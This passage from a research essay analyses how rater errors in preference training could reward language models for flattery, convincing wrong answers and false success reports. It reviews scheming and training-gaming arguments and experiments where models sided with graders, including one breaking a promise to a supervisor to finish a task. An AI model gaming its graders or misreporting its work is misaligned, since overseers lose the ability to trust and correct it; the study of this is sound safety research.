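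The 53% figure also assumes that the effects of style and correctness add. Raters may instead work in two steps, so that those who notice the error reject the answer however it looks, and the rest choose by appearance. A 75–25 split would then mean that half the raters notice the error and the other half split evenly. With three style features in its favor, the wrong answer would win 77% of the second group's choices, or 39% of all comparisons. Under this assumption, formatting cannot raise a wrong answer's share of the choices above the share of raters who miss its error.

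A model can gain by changing the substance of an answer when raters miss errors. If a share m of raters miss the error and choose at random, and the rest choose the correct answer, the correct answer wins 1 − m/2 of the time. At a miss rate of 80% it wins 60%, so being correct gives no more advantage than using a list. Even if every rater missed the error, the wrong answer would only tie. To win more than half the time, it needs an appealing feature that a correct answer can't have. Agreement with a user's false belief is one example, because a correct answer has to contradict the user. Another is a report that a booking succeeded when it failed. If 80% of raters miss the error and 70% of those prefer the wrong answer, it wins 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of comparisons.

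A model could probably gain the most from rater errors when it can't find the right answer. Its best output by the intended standard is then to admit that, but crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments marked answers down more for refusing than for any other fault. Raters who notice the error in a wrong answer should prefer the admission, but those who miss it will usually prefer the answer that seems to solve their problem. A convincing wrong answer therefore wins about as often as raters miss its error.

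### Low, middle and high estimates

The table applies the formula to three kinds of gap. Only the sizes come from measurements, and even those need some interpretation.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer | Leaves out a justified hedge | Agrees with a mistaken user | Makes a convincing case for something false |
| Better answer | Keeps the hedge | Corrects the user | Admits that the model doesn't know |
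| Share of prompts (assumed) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Size of gap (measured elsewhere) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Foresight (assumed) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Survival (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average gain | 0.0006 | 0.014 | 0.15 |

The low size is the smaller estimate of how much raters in Zhou and colleagues' data preferred plain answers to hedged ones. The middle size corresponds to raters choosing the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena. This middle size is probably too high for annotators, because many of the users in those data were right, and too low for Chatbot Arena's voters when they were wrong about moral questions.

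The high value comes from Wen and colleagues' experiment, where raters accepted 70% of wrong answers after the model was trained with the general reward. It is based on the assumption that everyone who accepted a wrong answer would have preferred it to an admission of ignorance, and that everyone else would have preferred the admission. Before the model was trained, raters accepted 47% of wrong answers, so on the same assumption 53% would have preferred the admission.

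The high estimate, an average gain of 0.15, would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to about 54%. The middle estimate would raise it to 50.3%, and the low one would have no visible effect. The high estimate is about 270 times the low one. Differences in the measured sizes of rater biases account for a factor of nine, and differences in the assumptions for a factor of almost 30, so better measurements of rater bias alone would not narrow the range much. Knowing how often real training prompts have such a gap would help more. Researchers could estimate this by having experts write the best possible answer to each prompt in a random sample and asking ordinary raters to compare it with the most persuasive alternatives.

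Some evidence suggests the gain is in the lower half of the range. In the study by Conlon and Schwardmann, extra encouragement made a chatbot seem slightly less useful, and the shopping assistant that had learned to mislead its customers got about the same immediate ratings as the honest one. But those comparisons involved particular trained models, and neither model was choosing the best-rated answer it could have written.

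A model could gain more, and more safely, by changing how it presents its answers. Lists had an effect of about 0.64 in ordinary preference data, four times the high estimate, and a model can add them to correct answers. Even so, length had the strongest effect of any style feature in PRISM, and that effect was only about a tenth of the typical gap between the best and worst answers in a conversation.

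A small average can also conceal strong pressure on a few prompts. Suppose a behaviour starts at 10%, and training has a strength of β = 5, which is within the range implied by the experiment with biased votes on names. The reweighting formula then gives these results:

| Share after training | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit limited to prompts with the gap | 12% | 30% | 89% |
| A general policy of aiming at ratings | 10.0% | 10.6% | 19% |

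The calculation for the habit leaves out foresight because trial and error can reinforce a habit without prediction. The calculation for the general policy treats it as one trait that applies to every prompt and earns the average gain. In the middle case, training triples the habit of agreeing with mistaken users and has almost no effect on the general policy. Rater errors seem much more likely to produce particular bad habits than a model that reasons about its raters, unless something else favours the general policy.

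### Why ordinary error rates are not upper bounds

A miss rate measured on an ordinary sample is an average over the errors the model happens to make. A model optimized for ratings would tend to make the errors that raters miss, so the relevant figure is how often raters accept the most convincing wrong answer it could produce.

Suppose wrong answers score 1.10 below a typical correct answer on average, as in the 75% example, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 1.4% of wrong answers would then score higher than the typical correct answer. Researchers who tested 50 wrong answers would find no such answer about half the time, and could easily conclude that raters reliably prefer the truth. But a model that could draft 100 wrong answers and predict their scores would have a 76% chance of finding at least one.

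A fair comparison must also let the model choose among correct answers. On average, the best of 100 draws from a bell curve is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.5. If there are 100 ways to be wrong and ten ways to be right, and correct answers vary as much as wrong ones, the gap between the best of each is about 0.6, down from 1.10. Raters still prefer the correct answer about 65% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, the gap shrinks to 0.13 and they prefer the correct answer only 53% of the time. With 10,000 ways to be wrong, the gap disappears even at the smaller standard deviation.

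Selection is therefore most dangerous for questions that have one right answer and many plausible wrong ones. It is less dangerous for requests such as a birthday poem, where a model also has thousands of good answers to choose from. In the single-adviser experiments of Khan and colleagues, selection helped the wrong side more than the right side.

Published error rates can also be higher than the rate in a particular training run. Many come from hurried crowdworkers or from small models with unusual faults, and a developer could use better raters. But a low error rate among those raters would apply only to the outputs sampled, and wouldn't limit how much a model could gain by finding other errors.

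### How much training still uses human ratings

The balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public. According to Lambert, many new teams leave out human data and use AI feedback or an existing reward model, because human data is slow and expensive to collect. As of 2026, no open model has come with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders can't calculate this balance even for models whose weights are public.

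Some spending on human data now goes to work other than rating, such as writing prompts and difficult tasks. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace ratings with automatic checks that reward a model for a correct final answer or for code that passes its tests. This method has become standard for training models to reason.

Automatic checks have systematic errors too. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that tests with a gap accept the same wrong programs every time, which makes the error as persistent as a bias shared by all raters. Zhang trained models on the same programming tasks with either the original tests or a stricter set. On held-out tasks, training with the original tests did at most limited harm on average. Zhang repeated the experiment on two more model families under a plan fixed in advance. An exploitable error in the reward therefore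 doesn't guarantee a large loss of quality, perhaps because correct programs also pass the tests and most tasks have no gap that the model can find.

AI judges also repeat some human errors, since many of them were trained on human judgments, and they add errors of their own. A model may be able to predict a judge that resembles it more easily than an unfamiliar human rater who has only three minutes, though this would depend on how similar the model and the judge are.

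If only a quarter of training prompts were rewarded based on human ratings, the average gains from human error would fall to a quarter of those in the table. On those prompts, a habit such as flattery would still have the same advantage. A model that generally aimed for a high score could gain from the errors of any grader, human or automatic, so relying less on human ratings might change which errors it gains from without reducing their total size.

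### From rater errors to training gaming

Cotra's 2022 essay contains the best-known argument that rater errors could produce such a general policy. Cotra imagines a company that trains one model with human feedback on a very wide range of tasks and takes only simple safety measures. To do well on these tasks, the model has to understand the world, including how its own training works and how its raters think. The raters sometimes reward a flattering or misleading answer over an honest one. A model that is always honest will therefore score slightly below one that is honest only when that earns more reward, and training will favour the second. Cotra worries that the second model, which behaves well because people control its reward, might have reason to take that control from them if it became able to.

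More careful raters would narrow the gap, but Cotra doubts that they would close it, because the model may become better at predicting the raters than they are at checking its work. Penalties for dishonesty apply only when people catch it, so they can teach a model to avoid getting caught. Cotra also considers whether a model might become honest early in training, before it understands its raters, and then stay honest. That seems possible, but each later rater error would still reward exceptions to honesty.

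Carlsmith's 2023 report separates two motives that Cotra's argument can blur. A model might want reward for its own sake, or it might seek reward so that developers don't modify it before it can act on some other goal. Carlsmith calls the second kind of model a schemer. A schemer has a reason to score well even if ratings are perfect, so removing rater errors would remove one source of training gaming but leave others. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train goal-directed models capable of it.

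The report also identifies forces in the other direction. A schemer has to spend effort working out how to serve its long-term plan, while a model that simply wants to do the task can spend that effort on the task. Training may also have slack, meaning that it doesn't push hard enough to eliminate every model with a slightly lower reward. An average gain of 0.014 could easily fall within this slack, but a gain of 0.15 probably would not.

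A different objection is that a model can get high reward without thinking about reward. Alex Turner made this point in 2022, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues accept it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model can learn to agree with users, format its answers and sound confident as separate habits. Together these habits might produce most of the available gain, in which case training would do little to replace them with a policy that reaches the same answers by reasoning about raters.

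The habits have a disadvantage if training is varied, because each works only on certain prompts and the model has to learn it separately. Reward-seeking, in which the model asks what the grader wants, works everywhere. *Physics of RL* studies this trade-off in a toy mathematical model and finds that reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires diversity to rise by a roughly constant factor. Most arguments about why traits spread during training are still qualitative. Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose using their Trait Selection Decomposition to compare and test such arguments with measurements.

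The strongest answer to the objection that average gains are small may be that a general policy has an advantage in varied training. Such a policy can spread without rater errors if it also helps a model work out what an unclear task requires. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the mechanism with a simple simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, not on a separate trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative, as the covariance formula for sycophancy predicts.

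Hitchhiking can also work against deception. Correct answers probably get higher ratings than wrong ones on most prompts, so careful reasoning and accurate knowledge increase with the reward, and honesty may too. Chandna and colleagues make a related argument about their corrected training run, in which the model had so much to gain from answering truthfully that they saw little reason for it to learn to mislead.

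The argument that a model might game its training doesn't depend on reward being its exact goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that reward-seeking is a plausible motive because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, and that several related motives fit the same description. Evidence against reward-seeking itself would therefore not rule out these related motives.

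### Whether models side with the grader

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model aims at its grader's approval or its developers' intentions, because both aims usually lead to the same answers. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy was more likely than the other to use the style the grader preferred in its documents, the model was following the grader over the other authority.

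The reversal matters because a model might learn that graders like a certain style and conclude that users like it too. The models reasoned this way in early trials with only one authority. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples to imitate.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for each version. It also detected a change in a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks: the gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a much smaller change in a second cheating model, which matches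 Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

The main results come from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the strength of this trend varied by test. Preferences between the other authorities changed little.

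In another experiment, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
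| Early version | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

After reading that the grader rewarded finishing, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. So training had made its honesty depend much more on what it expected to score well.

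This is good evidence that a model can be willing to take an exploitable gain once it believes one exists. It is weaker evidence about the other quantities in the formula. The documents described what the grader rewarded, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could have found the gap unaided, and nobody measured how often such gaps occur in real training. The experiment also used automatic code graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model trained on human ratings may pay more attention to its raters in conversation, but they did not test this. These versions also had not gone through the safety training that OpenAI's released models receive.

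Other observations suggest that models sometimes look for grading errors to exploit. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions from the o3 run mentioned graders in 30–32% of their transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. One late version, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 after noticing stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The researchers chose such examples for their clarity, and tests that leave a grader's instructions in view are far easier to exploit than the unspoken habits of human raters.

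Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, cited by Højmark and colleagues, comes closer to measuring an actual gain. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, and the model's reward during training fell. Some of the reward therefore seems to have depended on that representation. Not all of the drop would count as exploitation if representing the grader also helped the model infer what its developers wanted, as it may have.

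Models can learn to exploit biases in a measure of human preference if they are trained to. Anthropic trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. The company later released an open version based on Llama 3.3 70B for other researchers to study. Because Anthropic created the behaviour deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often training would produce it by accident.

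The trend in o3 may not apply to all models. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on one model, and o3's training was probably far more extensive, so both results could be right. If varied training at scale makes a general policy worthwhile, a smaller run might teach a model only the separate habits.
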